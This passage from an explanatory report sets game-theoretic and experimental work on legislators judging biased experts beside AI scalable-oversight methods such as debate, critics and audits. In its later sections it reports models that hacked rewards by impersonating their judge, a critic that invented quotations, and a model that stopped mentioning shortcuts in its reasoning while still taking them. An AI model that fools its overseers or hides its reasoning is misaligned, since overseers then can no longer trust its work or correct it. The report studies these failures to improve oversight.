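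This evidence suggests that lawmakers are willing to learn from research when it doesn't threaten their political commitments, but that more research alone is not enough. Safeguard and the Strategic Defense Initiative did involve those commitments, and many members had taken sides before the hearings. The experiments in Brazil and Denmark also didn't test the hardest part of a legislator's problem, which is deciding whether to believe an expert who would profit from the answer. The politicians in those experiments received figures from a survey or findings from researchers.

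## Theory and experiments on laypeople judging between experts

Economists have extensively studied advisers who profit from the listener's decision. Most of their models start from cheap talk, which is advice that costs nothing to give and that the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a listener can believe a moderately biased expert, but only if the expert is vague.

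### One biased expert

Suppose an agency's expert advises a legislator on how much of a proposed radar network to build. The state is the share that would be best, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), with every value equally likely. Only the expert knows the state. The expert sends a message, which may be true or false, and the legislator then chooses a share to build, called the action.

The legislator wants the action to match the state, and their loss is the square of the difference between the two. The expert wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount, the bias b, and their loss is the square of the distance from that target. Both know b.

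Suppose b is 0.1. If the legislator took the expert's figure at face value, the expert would add 0.1 to it. If the legislator expected this and subtracted 0.1, the expert would add 0.2, and so on, so no exact figure is credible.

But the expert can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". A legislator who hears "below 0.3" does best to build 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above 0.3" does best to build 0.65. If the state is exactly 0.3, the expert would like 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. If the state is lower, the expert prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, 0.65, so the expert tells the truth in both cases.

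For any bias, the dividing line a has to be the point at which the expert is indifferent between the two actions:

a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (a + 1)/2], so a = ½ − 2b

When b reaches 0.25, the line falls to 0 and no value lies below it, so an expert with that much bias or more can tell the legislator nothing.

Without advice, the legislator would build 0.5, with an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The vague advice reduces this to:

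(0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.031

A less biased expert can be more precise. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, work through the case where the bias b is 0.025. The expert can then credibly place the state in one of four ranges, divided at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the average squared error falls to about 0.008. The ranges get wider towards the top, so an expert who wants more spending is least informative when a lot of spending is justified.

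Many advisers with a stake in a decision want the same outcome whatever the facts are. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, such an adviser can inform the listener only if the adviser doesn't care which of the available messages to send. A contractor with one weapon to sell does care, because one message leads to a sale and another doesn't. If Congress can only vote yes or no, the contractor's unsupported word should therefore not affect the vote.

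### Adding a second expert

Krishna and Morgan then let the legislator consult two experts. Both know the true state of the world, they speak in turn, and each hears what the other says.

In the first example, both experts want more than the legislator does, one with a bias of 1/40 and the other with a bias of 1/9. The legislator's average squared error is 0.0083 after hearing only the less biased expert, and 0.0332 after hearing only the other. If neither expert knew about the other, combining their advice would reduce the error slightly, to 0.0081. But when they do know about each other, and both affect the decision, the error is at least 0.0247, because the expert who speaks first can exaggerate a little, confident that a colleague who leans the same way won't object. The legislator does best to ignore the more biased expert.

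This depends on both experts having the same information. In practice, an Army officer and a contractor's engineer may share a bias but have different test data, so hearing both could be worthwhile.

Experts with opposite biases do help. Suppose Ann speaks first and wants too small a network, while Bob has a bias of 0.1 towards too large a one. The legislator builds what Ann recommends unless Bob recommends a figure at least 0.2 higher, in which case the legislator follows Bob.

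If the state is 0.5, Bob would like 0.6. When Ann truthfully says 0.5, the lowest figure Bob can substitute is 0.7, which is no closer to 0.6, so he lets hers stand. If Ann tries to reduce the network by saying 0.45, Bob can say 0.65, which he prefers, and the network ends up larger than if she had told the truth.

The legislator learns the exact state whenever it is below 0.8. Above that, Bob cannot name a figure 0.2 higher, and the legislator learns only that the state is above 0.8. The average squared error is:

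0.2³ ÷ 12 ≈ 0.0007

Bob's advice alone would leave an error of 0.031. If his bias were 0.3, his advice alone would be useless, but the two experts together would still reveal any state below 0.4.

The benefit disappears if both experts are what Krishna and Morgan call extremists, which in this example means that each has a bias of at least 0.5. Congress might therefore learn more from critics who would accept a good missile defence and supporters who would reject a bad one than from people whose positions never change.

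Krishna and Morgan also prove that experts who speak in turn will not reveal the truth in every possible state. If the experts instead answer at the same time, and both want a higher figure than the legislator does, the legislator can act on the lower of their two answers. As long as one expert tells the truth, the other cannot raise the result by exaggerating. The experts could still raise it by agreeing beforehand to exaggerate together.

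A legislator with more than one thing to decide can do better. Suppose the legislator must choose the radar network's site as well as its size. An Army engineer wants the network too large but doesn't care where it goes, while a local mayor wants it in the wrong place but doesn't care how large it is. If both know the best answer to both questions, the legislator can ask the engineer about the site and the mayor about the size, and neither has a reason to lie.

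Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that with several issues and at least two experts, full revelation is possible in nearly all cases, however large the conflicts of interest. An earlier abstract of the paper gives sufficient conditions: losses grow with the square of the distance from the ideal outcome, as in the radar example, the experts report simultaneously, and their ideal outcomes are linearly independent. With two issues, the last condition means that the two experts' biases don't lie along a single line, which rules out experts who want exactly opposite things.

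In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested this idea in a laboratory, using two issues with two possible answers each. Listeners got more information from two advisers than from one. How much they got depended partly on whether an adviser's interests matched the listener's on one of the issues. The method would be harder to use in Congress, because a mayor with no stake in a radar's size probably doesn't know what size it should be.

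### Claims that an expert can prove

Cheap talk is an extreme case, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Those models go back to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981. Milgrom and John Roberts developed this approach in 1986 for listeners who depend on interested parties for information.

Suppose a contractor has fired an interceptor ten times and can show a committee the test log or withhold it, but cannot forge it. A contractor with ten hits will show the log. The committee then knows that a contractor who withholds it had at most nine hits, and probably fewer, so a contractor with nine hits will show the log too. The same reasoning applies to eight hits, then seven, and so on down to one. If the committee assumes that any contractor who withholds the log had no hits, every contractor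 with at least one hit will show it.

This stops working when the committee doesn't know whether there is a log. Suppose there is an even chance that the contractor never ran the tests and cannot prove it. If it did run them, 0, 5 and 10 hits were equally likely. Without a log, the committee would expect 5 hits in ten. Contractors with 5 or 10 hits disclose them, so silence comes from those who ran no tests (probability 1/2) and those with no hits (probability 1/6). The committee's best estimate after silence is:

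(1/2 × 5 + 1/6 × 0) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 3.75 hits

A contractor whose interceptor missed every time can now pass for one with nearly four hits, while an honest contractor that ran no tests gets a lower estimate than it deserves.

Advisers can also have legitimate reasons to stay silent. The University of Utah said it was protecting its patents, and the Defense Department withheld three chapters of OTA's 1988 missile defence study for security reasons. A listener cannot then infer the worst, because an adviser with good results might stay silent for the same reason. A committee can reduce the problem by demanding a list of every test before it asks for the results, or by having staff with security clearances read material withheld from the public.

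An opponent can help a listener who doesn't know what to ask for. Milgrom and Roberts showed that even an unsophisticated listener can reach a fully informed decision if the rival parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whatever evidence exists, one of them will want to reveal it. This works only if the opponent has the evidence. Drell and Goldberger knew what the O'Neill panel had concluded about Safeguard because they had served on it, but Patriot's outside critics did not have the Army's data books.

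Witnesses can contradict each other even when the evidence favors one side. *Dueling Experts, Evidence Production, and Imperfect Verification* models experts who present good evidence when it supports their side and manufacture bad evidence when it doesn't, so they disagree in every case. The judge still receives all the good evidence available, and the quality of the experts makes no difference to the verdict. A committee in that position should examine the evidence instead of comparing the witnesses' careers, though it may struggle to tell good evidence from bad.

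An expert may be able to prove only part of a claim. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, ran an experiment in which an informed sender gave a listener a two-part message. In some versions the listener could verify neither part, and in others the listener or the sender chose one part to verify. Verifying one part helped the listener, even though the other remained unverified.

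### Why advocates may search harder

In the models so far, experts already have the relevant information, but in practice someone has to find it first. In the late 1990s the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued that two advocates may search more thoroughly than one neutral investigator.

Suppose a committee will leave a reactor programme unchanged unless someone finds a reason to expand or cut it. A search for each kind of reason succeeds 40 percent of the time. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the programme stays the same. The committee cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can pay a bonus only when the programme changes.

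An investigator who searches for one kind of reason has a 40 percent chance of the bonus. Searching for both raises the chance only to:

2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 percent

The extra search adds just 8 percentage points because it may undo what the investigator has already found. Suppose the committee instead hires an advocate for each side and pays each a bonus only when the programme moves that advocate's way. An advocate who searches has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent chance of the bonus, compared with zero for one who doesn't, so the reward for searching is three times as strong as the investigator's reward for the extra search.

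The argument is weaker if an employer can reward neutral people for thorough work, as GAO can with its auditors. Advocates may also hide evidence that helps the other side, and one may have much more money than the other. Still, people with a stake sometimes catch what neutral people miss. Canavan's laboratory had an interest in beam weapons, and he found errors that a panel of eminent physicists had overlooked.

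### Experiments with competing experts

Political scientists have tested some of these predictions with mathematics problems, which have known answers. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, recruited 324 adults from undergraduate classes at a large public university. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a question from the SAT, a US university admissions test. They gained 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for leaving it blank.

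Before each problem, the experimenters picked two participants as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for each person who then answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each person who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. Each expert recommended an answer, true or false. The other participants knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which expert was on their side.

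In other versions, experts paid a penalty for every lie, or the experimenters checked their statements and replaced false ones with the truth before anyone saw them. In another, the experts exchanged up to three rounds of reasons, and participants read the transcript. The table shows, in percentage points, how truth-telling changed relative to the version with competition alone, and how correct answers changed relative to people who had no advice.

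| Version | Experts telling the truth | Participants answering correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition alone | comparison group | +14 (could be chance) |
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 | +56 |
| $1 penalty for lying | +41 | +51 |
| Certain check, no penalty | no clear change | +54 |
| 50% chance of a check, no penalty | no clear change | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 penalty if caught | +41 | +46 |
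| Exchange of reasons | no clear change | +44 |

Competition between experts did little on its own to improve participants' answers on average, roughly as cheap talk theory predicts when two opposed experts are indistinguishable. But participants did much better when both experts truthfully recommended the same answer. They apparently assumed that rivals who agreed were telling the truth. This assumption was unjustified in theory, but the two experts lied together only twice.

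The most surprising result is that a $1 penalty for lying made experts about as honest as a $15 penalty did, even though an expert could earn as much as $5.50 by misleading a typical group of 11. Congress cannot easily copy this penalty, because the experimenters knew the right answer and could punish every lie, while a committee first has to discover the lie. The 50 percent check is closer to what a committee can do, but without a penalty it had no clear effect on the experts' honesty. Even this check went further than an audit could, because the experimenters removed the falsehoods they caught, and no audit can do that before a witness speaks.

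When experts exchanged reasons, the expert on the participants' side always told the truth and the other always lied. Participants still did much better than people without advice, so the reasons must have helped. This supports the science court's use of cross-examination, but a later analysis found an important limit.

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, separated easy problems from hard ones, which fewer than half of the people without advice had solved. These are the estimated average earnings per problem, in cents:

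| Version | Easy problems | Hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 29 | 2 |
| Competition alone | 25 | 13 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 44 | 36 |
| Certain check, no penalty | 45 | 38 |
| 50% chance of a check, no penalty | 50 | −9 |
| Exchange of reasons | 45 | 12 |

The experts' reasons helped most on easier problems, where participants needed less help. On hard problems, participants who read the reasons did no better than those who saw only the two recommendations. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too difficult to follow, or that the exchange turned into accusations of lying.

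On hard problems, people lost money on average when there was an occasional check without a penalty, so the check may have made them too trusting. But it would be a mistake to rely heavily on that figure.

With a 50 percent check, participants earned 43 cents on hard problems when the penalty was $1 and 14 cents when it was $2. This difference is hard to explain unless much of the variation is chance.

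Boudreau and McCubbins also report that exchanging reasons closed the gap between people with high and low SAT mathematics scores. The evidence for this is weak, because the high scorers earned 7 cents more per problem both without advice and with free exchanges of reasons. The difference was no longer statistically significant with the exchanges only because the estimate was less precise. Both groups improved by similar amounts.

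Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) had mock jurors read a trial transcript, varying the quality of the defence expert's research and whether the prosecution called an opposing expert in reply. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general but no better at recognising flawed research, even when the reply addressed the methods of that research. A committee that reacted the same way would doubt sound advice as well as unsound advice.

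The results may differ because people could check some arguments more easily than others. Someone who sees the right step in an easy mathematics problem can confirm it, but a juror who hears that a study lacked a proper control group may not know how much that matters.

### Goldman's and Anderson's criteria

Philosophers have asked what laypeople can do when they cannot check an expert's argument. Goldman compares them to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for similar checks on intellectual experts in five sources of evidence: the rivals' arguments, other experts' agreement, credentials, interests and track records. Laypeople can sometimes check a track record even in a difficult field. Most people cannot follow an astronomer's calculation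 of an eclipse, but they can see whether it happens on the predicted day.

In a 2011 paper on democracy and scientific testimony, Elizabeth Anderson proposed criteria for judging experts that citizens could apply with a basic education and internet access. The first is whether the experts have relevant training and are active in research. The second is whether they are honest, which includes disclosing conflicts of interest and not misrepresenting opponents. The third is whether they reason responsibly. Someone who avoids peer review, or repeats a claim without answering published refutations, does badly on this third criterion. Anderson says citizens should then look for a consensus among the experts who pass.

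Her test of responsible reasoning is useful to a committee because its staff can document the evidence. For example, they can find out whether a witness has replied to a published criticism without deciding whether the reply is right.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy strongly criticizes both lists. He accepts that people use such criteria and that the criteria indicate reliability, but he doubts that novices can use them well enough to correct misplaced trust. A well-prepared advocate may answer objections more smoothly than a real expert who debates badly, so success in argument may show only skill and familiarity with the subject.

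Experts' agreement means more when they reach their views independently, but scientists have to rely on one another. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, and co-authors on a large study often cannot repeat each other's work. Levy argues that a novice needs to know a lot about a field to tell whether its members rely on each other too much. People who reject a consensus often dismiss it as groupthink, and a novice may be unable to show they are wrong. Citation counts have the same weakness, because scientists tend to cite people their colleagues already take seriously.

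Levy concludes that the criteria mostly extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the wrong sources will ask those sources who is qualified and honest, and will get the wrong answers. He would promote better trust instead of teaching novices to choose between experts.

This is a serious problem for a citizen reading alone about climate change, but less so for a committee, which has staff, can question witnesses again and can sometimes demand documents. Fulbright's questions about Packard's consultations were much like asking whether an eyewitness had been at the scene. The committee that considered cold fusion had better evidence of independence than a count of supporters, because national laboratories had built their own cells and measured the heat. Levy's objection still applies to disputes like the one over Minuteman's survival, where eminent experts on both sides could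 answer each other's arguments.

### Where the models fit Congress

The models explain why the 1968 hearings on missile defence were less useful than those of 1969. In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee heard only supporters, so another witness was unlikely to correct an exaggeration. The models also help explain why Congress did better than Utah's legislature on cold fusion. Congress could wait for tests that the University of Utah didn't control.

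The assumption that listeners know each expert's bias is often wrong. Fulbright was trying to learn about bias when he asked whether Laird's scientists held defence contracts. Asking experts to describe their own biases may not be enough, because their answers are cheap talk too. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) models this problem with a listener who chooses an adviser after hearing the candidates describe their own biases. Even the direction of a bias can be unclear. A rule that slowed AI development could erode Anthropic's lead or protect it, so a legislator doesn't know which way to adjust the company's advice.

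Experts may also cooperate. Two witnesses who disagree about a reactor design may both want Congress to spend more on reactor research, in which case neither gains by saying the research is unnecessary. An adversarial hearing can expose a bias that divides the witnesses, but not one they share. To challenge a shared bias, the committee would need a witness from outside the field, who might know too little to contradict the experts.

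The least realistic assumption is that the experts know the truth. Lu (2017) examined what happens when experts may observe the state imperfectly and the listener wants a method that still works. Full revelation is then impossible, but consulting experts with small, opposite biases still helps. Real experts may also be sincerely wrong. The 1975 reactor study gave a narrow range of uncertainty that its engineers apparently believed, so a penalty for lying would not have changed their testimony, but a critic who had different data or had checked the control rod calculation could have changed it.

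## Checking AI advisers that know more than their overseers

People who use advanced AI systems often can't check the work themselves, much like a senator listening to a radar engineer. A model can write a program too long for its user to read, or reach a conclusion in a field the user has never studied. Scalable oversight refers to methods that people or weaker AI systems can use to supervise more capable AI systems.

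An AI system can be a biased adviser even though it has no salary or defence contract to protect. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that a human or AI judge approves of, and a model can earn that reward with a correct answer or with one that only looks correct. A model that has learned to make its answers look correct resembles an adviser with a stake in the outcome, because its reward depended on what the judge concluded.

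Overseers of AI may find it harder than Congress did to get an independent second opinion. Fulbright could call Drell and Goldberger, who understood Safeguard about as well as Foster did and could safely contradict him. If AI systems surpass every human expert in a subject, the only other advisers of similar ability will be AI systems too. Some may be copies of the system being checked, with the same errors and, if training has gone wrong, the same unintended aims.

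### Errors that AI advisers share

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall in step. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

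Suppose that n advisers are equally accurate and that every pair's errors have the same correlation, r. Averaging their answers then reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent advisers would:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three people with a correlation of 0.2 between them are equivalent to about 2.1 independent advisers. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2, and 15 such models to only about 1.3.

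Taking a majority vote among AI advisers has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but an overseer who didn't know the law couldn't have told which one.

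These figures describe particular models, and newer ones may differ. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem. Agreement among AI advisers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one of them is wrong.

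### How AI debate is meant to work

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to use such disagreement. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

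"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems debating where a user should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, and doesn't have to compare beaches or temperatures.

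They also describe a debate about counting prime numbers, which shows why debate could help a weak judge. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose a system falsely answers 170, and the judge has no time to count them. The system must also state how many primes there are below 500 and how many from 500 to 999. Those two figures have to add up to 170, so at least one is false. The opponent points to a false one, and the system has to split that range in half as well. After about ten rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For a billion numbers, this takes about 30 rounds.

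In theory, perfect debaters could help a judge with modest computing power reach the right answer to any problem in a large class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues treated this result as an analogy, because people are not reliable computer programs.

Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, and the judge was a simple program that could see only six pixels of each picture. When the experimenters chose the pixels at random, the program recognised the digit 59.4 percent of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time. The dishonest debater had to name its digit in advance, as the science court would have made advocates list their claims. Without that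 rule, the honest debater won 74.4 percent of the time. The debaters also couldn't fake a pixel, whereas a judge can't always count on evidence being genuine.

Unlike opposing lawyers, the two AI debaters may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. But Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might keep believing what they already thought. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from the same year, asked whether people could judge debaters who surpassed them at persuasion and deception.

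### Arguments too long to check

The debate about primes works because the opponent can tell which half of the range contains the false count. Suppose instead that a system supports a false conclusion with 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither it nor its opponent can tell which. The opponent knows something is wrong but has only a 1 percent chance of picking the false claim at random. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in experiments reported in 2020.

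The original theory also assumed that an honest debater could carry out impossibly long calculations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest system could win with a practical amount of computing, even against an opponent that used far more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that would mean explaining in detail why every part of the code works.

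Two years later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offered a different solution. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low.

In the example with 100 claims, the estimator can give each claim a 99 percent probability of being true. This is reasonable because one claim in 100 is false, and the prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. But the conclusion depends on all 100 claims, and a 1 percent doubt about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The estimator can therefore win without finding the false claim.

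A correct argument can fail for the same reason if it needs every one of 100 delicate steps. The method is guaranteed to accept a sound argument only if the argument holds up when the probabilities change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments stable. A programmer could make an argument more stable by running many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. Rejecting a sound argument is usually safer than accepting a false one, but it may leave an overseer with no answer when a decision is due. Three researchers found an error in how the first version of the theory defined stability, and a revised proof appeared in July 2026.

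### Experiments with human judges

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reviews early experiments with debate, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a story. In 2023, longer debates did help when the judges could not see the story and the debaters could quote from it. By 2024, researchers had found that judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. In experiments of this kind, debate may have helped mainly by giving judges passages they had not read.

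In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who already expected the AI to be right. They asked 192 participants four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on three of every four questions. They got 55 percent right on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model. They would have got 75 percent by copying its answers, but copying would have caught none of its mistakes.

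Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer and did better when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Researching an adviser's claims may therefore reassure an overseer who trusts the adviser, even when the claims are false.

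Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried to correct false beliefs through debate. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Among the roughly half who began with a false belief about the general subject, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent.

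Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy and use it as the standard comparison for debate. The group's accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

The debate group improved by 16 points, but it started 10 points lower than the consultancy group and finished only 9 points ahead. With roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, a 9-point gap could be due to chance. The experiment is fairly good evidence that debate corrected false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it left people better informed than a single adviser would have.

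### Experiments with AI judges

AI developers can't ask a person to judge every answer during training, so they often use a weaker model as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether adding a critic would make such a judge more accurate. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its answer. In the debate version, a second copy of that model, the critic, also stated whether it agreed. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct.

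The judge's score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The table shows how much the critic changed that score, and how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Change in score (points) | Judge checked the work, without debate (%) | Judge checked the work, with debate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
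| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67 | 53 |

In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to verify. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The first pair's gain also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent opinion.

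Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) and used the verdicts to train a model. They had a Gemini model solve mathematics problems for a weaker Gemini judge. The judge didn't see the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, nearly all its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge approved more and more answers while the model's real accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up after its peak. That peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed this share of the gap:

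(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 percent

The critic learned to fool the judge as well. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless the designers restrict it.

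*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation between models as an alternative to debate. It used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. Weak AI judges got 19.6 percent right alone and 49.2 percent after a debate, about the same as tossing a coin between the two answers. They got 57.0 percent right after reading the two models' separate arguments, and 62.1 percent when the models worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. The weakest judges gained most from cooperation, while stronger ones did slightly better with debate.

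The advisers produced most of the gain. They nearly always reached agreement, and the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge who knew which model in each pair was usually more accurate, and always followed it, would have got 64.6 percent right. The method also assumes that the advisers are honest. If both shared a harmful aim, encouraging them to agree would remove the opponent who might have exposed it.

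### Why the results conflict

In these experiments, "debate" meant several things. In some, the debaters had information that the judge could not see, and debate gave them a reason to reveal it. When the judge can see everything but can't follow the reasoning, a debate may only add reasoning that the judge can't follow. Boudreau and McCubbins similarly found that people gained little from rival experts' reasons on hard mathematics problems.

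The judges' accuracy before debate matters too. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, when the judges weren't told to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 got 85.3 percent of the science questions right before debate, so it had little room to improve. Its accuracy fell to 78.9 percent after debate, which could be due to chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Three smaller models did worse after debate, and one fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

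Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate. Their results for AI judges fit this, but debate helped the human judges, for whom they assume the gap was widest. People may react differently to arguments, for example because they have had more practice at distrusting them.

The studies also tested rebuttals at different stages. Elasky and colleagues measured judges' verdicts on finished answers and found that extra rebuttals did not help. Kenton and colleagues, who trained the debaters, found that a rebuttal helped when the judge was very weak. Even if rebuttals change few verdicts on finished answers, they might still discourage a critic from learning to bluff during training.

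An overseer could test a particular critic and judge on questions with known answers before relying on them. But the test would not show how they behave when nobody knows the answer, and those are the questions that most need oversight.

### When the adviser is a better persuader

Debate offers some protection against a persuasive adviser because the opponent can be equally persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, show why an overseer may need that protection. AI systems and elite human debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's minds about British policy in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight paid hours.

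The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers restricted it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People's judgments of whether a persuader had lied were almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

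This is a serious problem for consultancy, and for any overseer who works with a single AI adviser. The implications for debate are less clear, because nobody in these conversations argued the other side. Two equally able systems might offset each other's influence, or the judge might follow whichever made more claims, as the judge in Google DeepMind's early trials did. The effect on opinion also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but a legislature could have voted before then.

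### The older checks applied to AI

Debate is the AI version of calling opposed witnesses. An evidence audit of an AI system would compare its report with records of what it did. If the system reports that its program passed all 40 tests, a clerk can count the passes in the computer's log. The Patriot audit is the best argument for this method. AI systems should be easier to audit than a missile battery because a computer can record every command they issue.

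The records must come from something the model does not control. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but training can make that reasoning an unreliable record. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run that had accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour had improved. Human organisations have a similar problem when managers punish people for writing down bad news.

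An overseer can get an independent review by giving a finished answer to a different model. The single critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment did roughly this, with good results in three of five pairs. But a reviewer that shares the first model's errors will miss them, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't help. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, discussion among seven copies of one model slightly lowered their accuracy, from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, which could be chance. In mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The mixed judges also had instructions to play people of different backgrounds, so the variety of models may not explain the whole gain.

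The 1978 reactor review suggests another precaution: including known critics. An overseer could plant mistakes in sample answers and choose reviewers that find many of them. This would only test for mistakes that people know how to plant, and a more capable system might make other kinds.

Replication works best when the outcome doesn't depend on a model's opinion. If an AI system designs a new battery, a laboratory can build it and measure how long it lasts. A second model asked to repeat the first one's reasoning may give the same wrong answer, as with the Colombian law questions. But physical tests take time, and an AI system could propose 1,000 designs in an hour, so the overseer would have to choose a few to build, perhaps with advice from another model.

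Track records are much easier to collect for AI than for human experts. A model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, while the Congressional Budget Office has to wait a year for each new budget result. But the answers may already have been in the model's training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* repeated its analysis on the 414 of its 568 questions that showed no sign of this problem, and found the same strong correlation between models' errors. Developers also replace their models often, and an old model's record may be a poor guide to its successor's performance.

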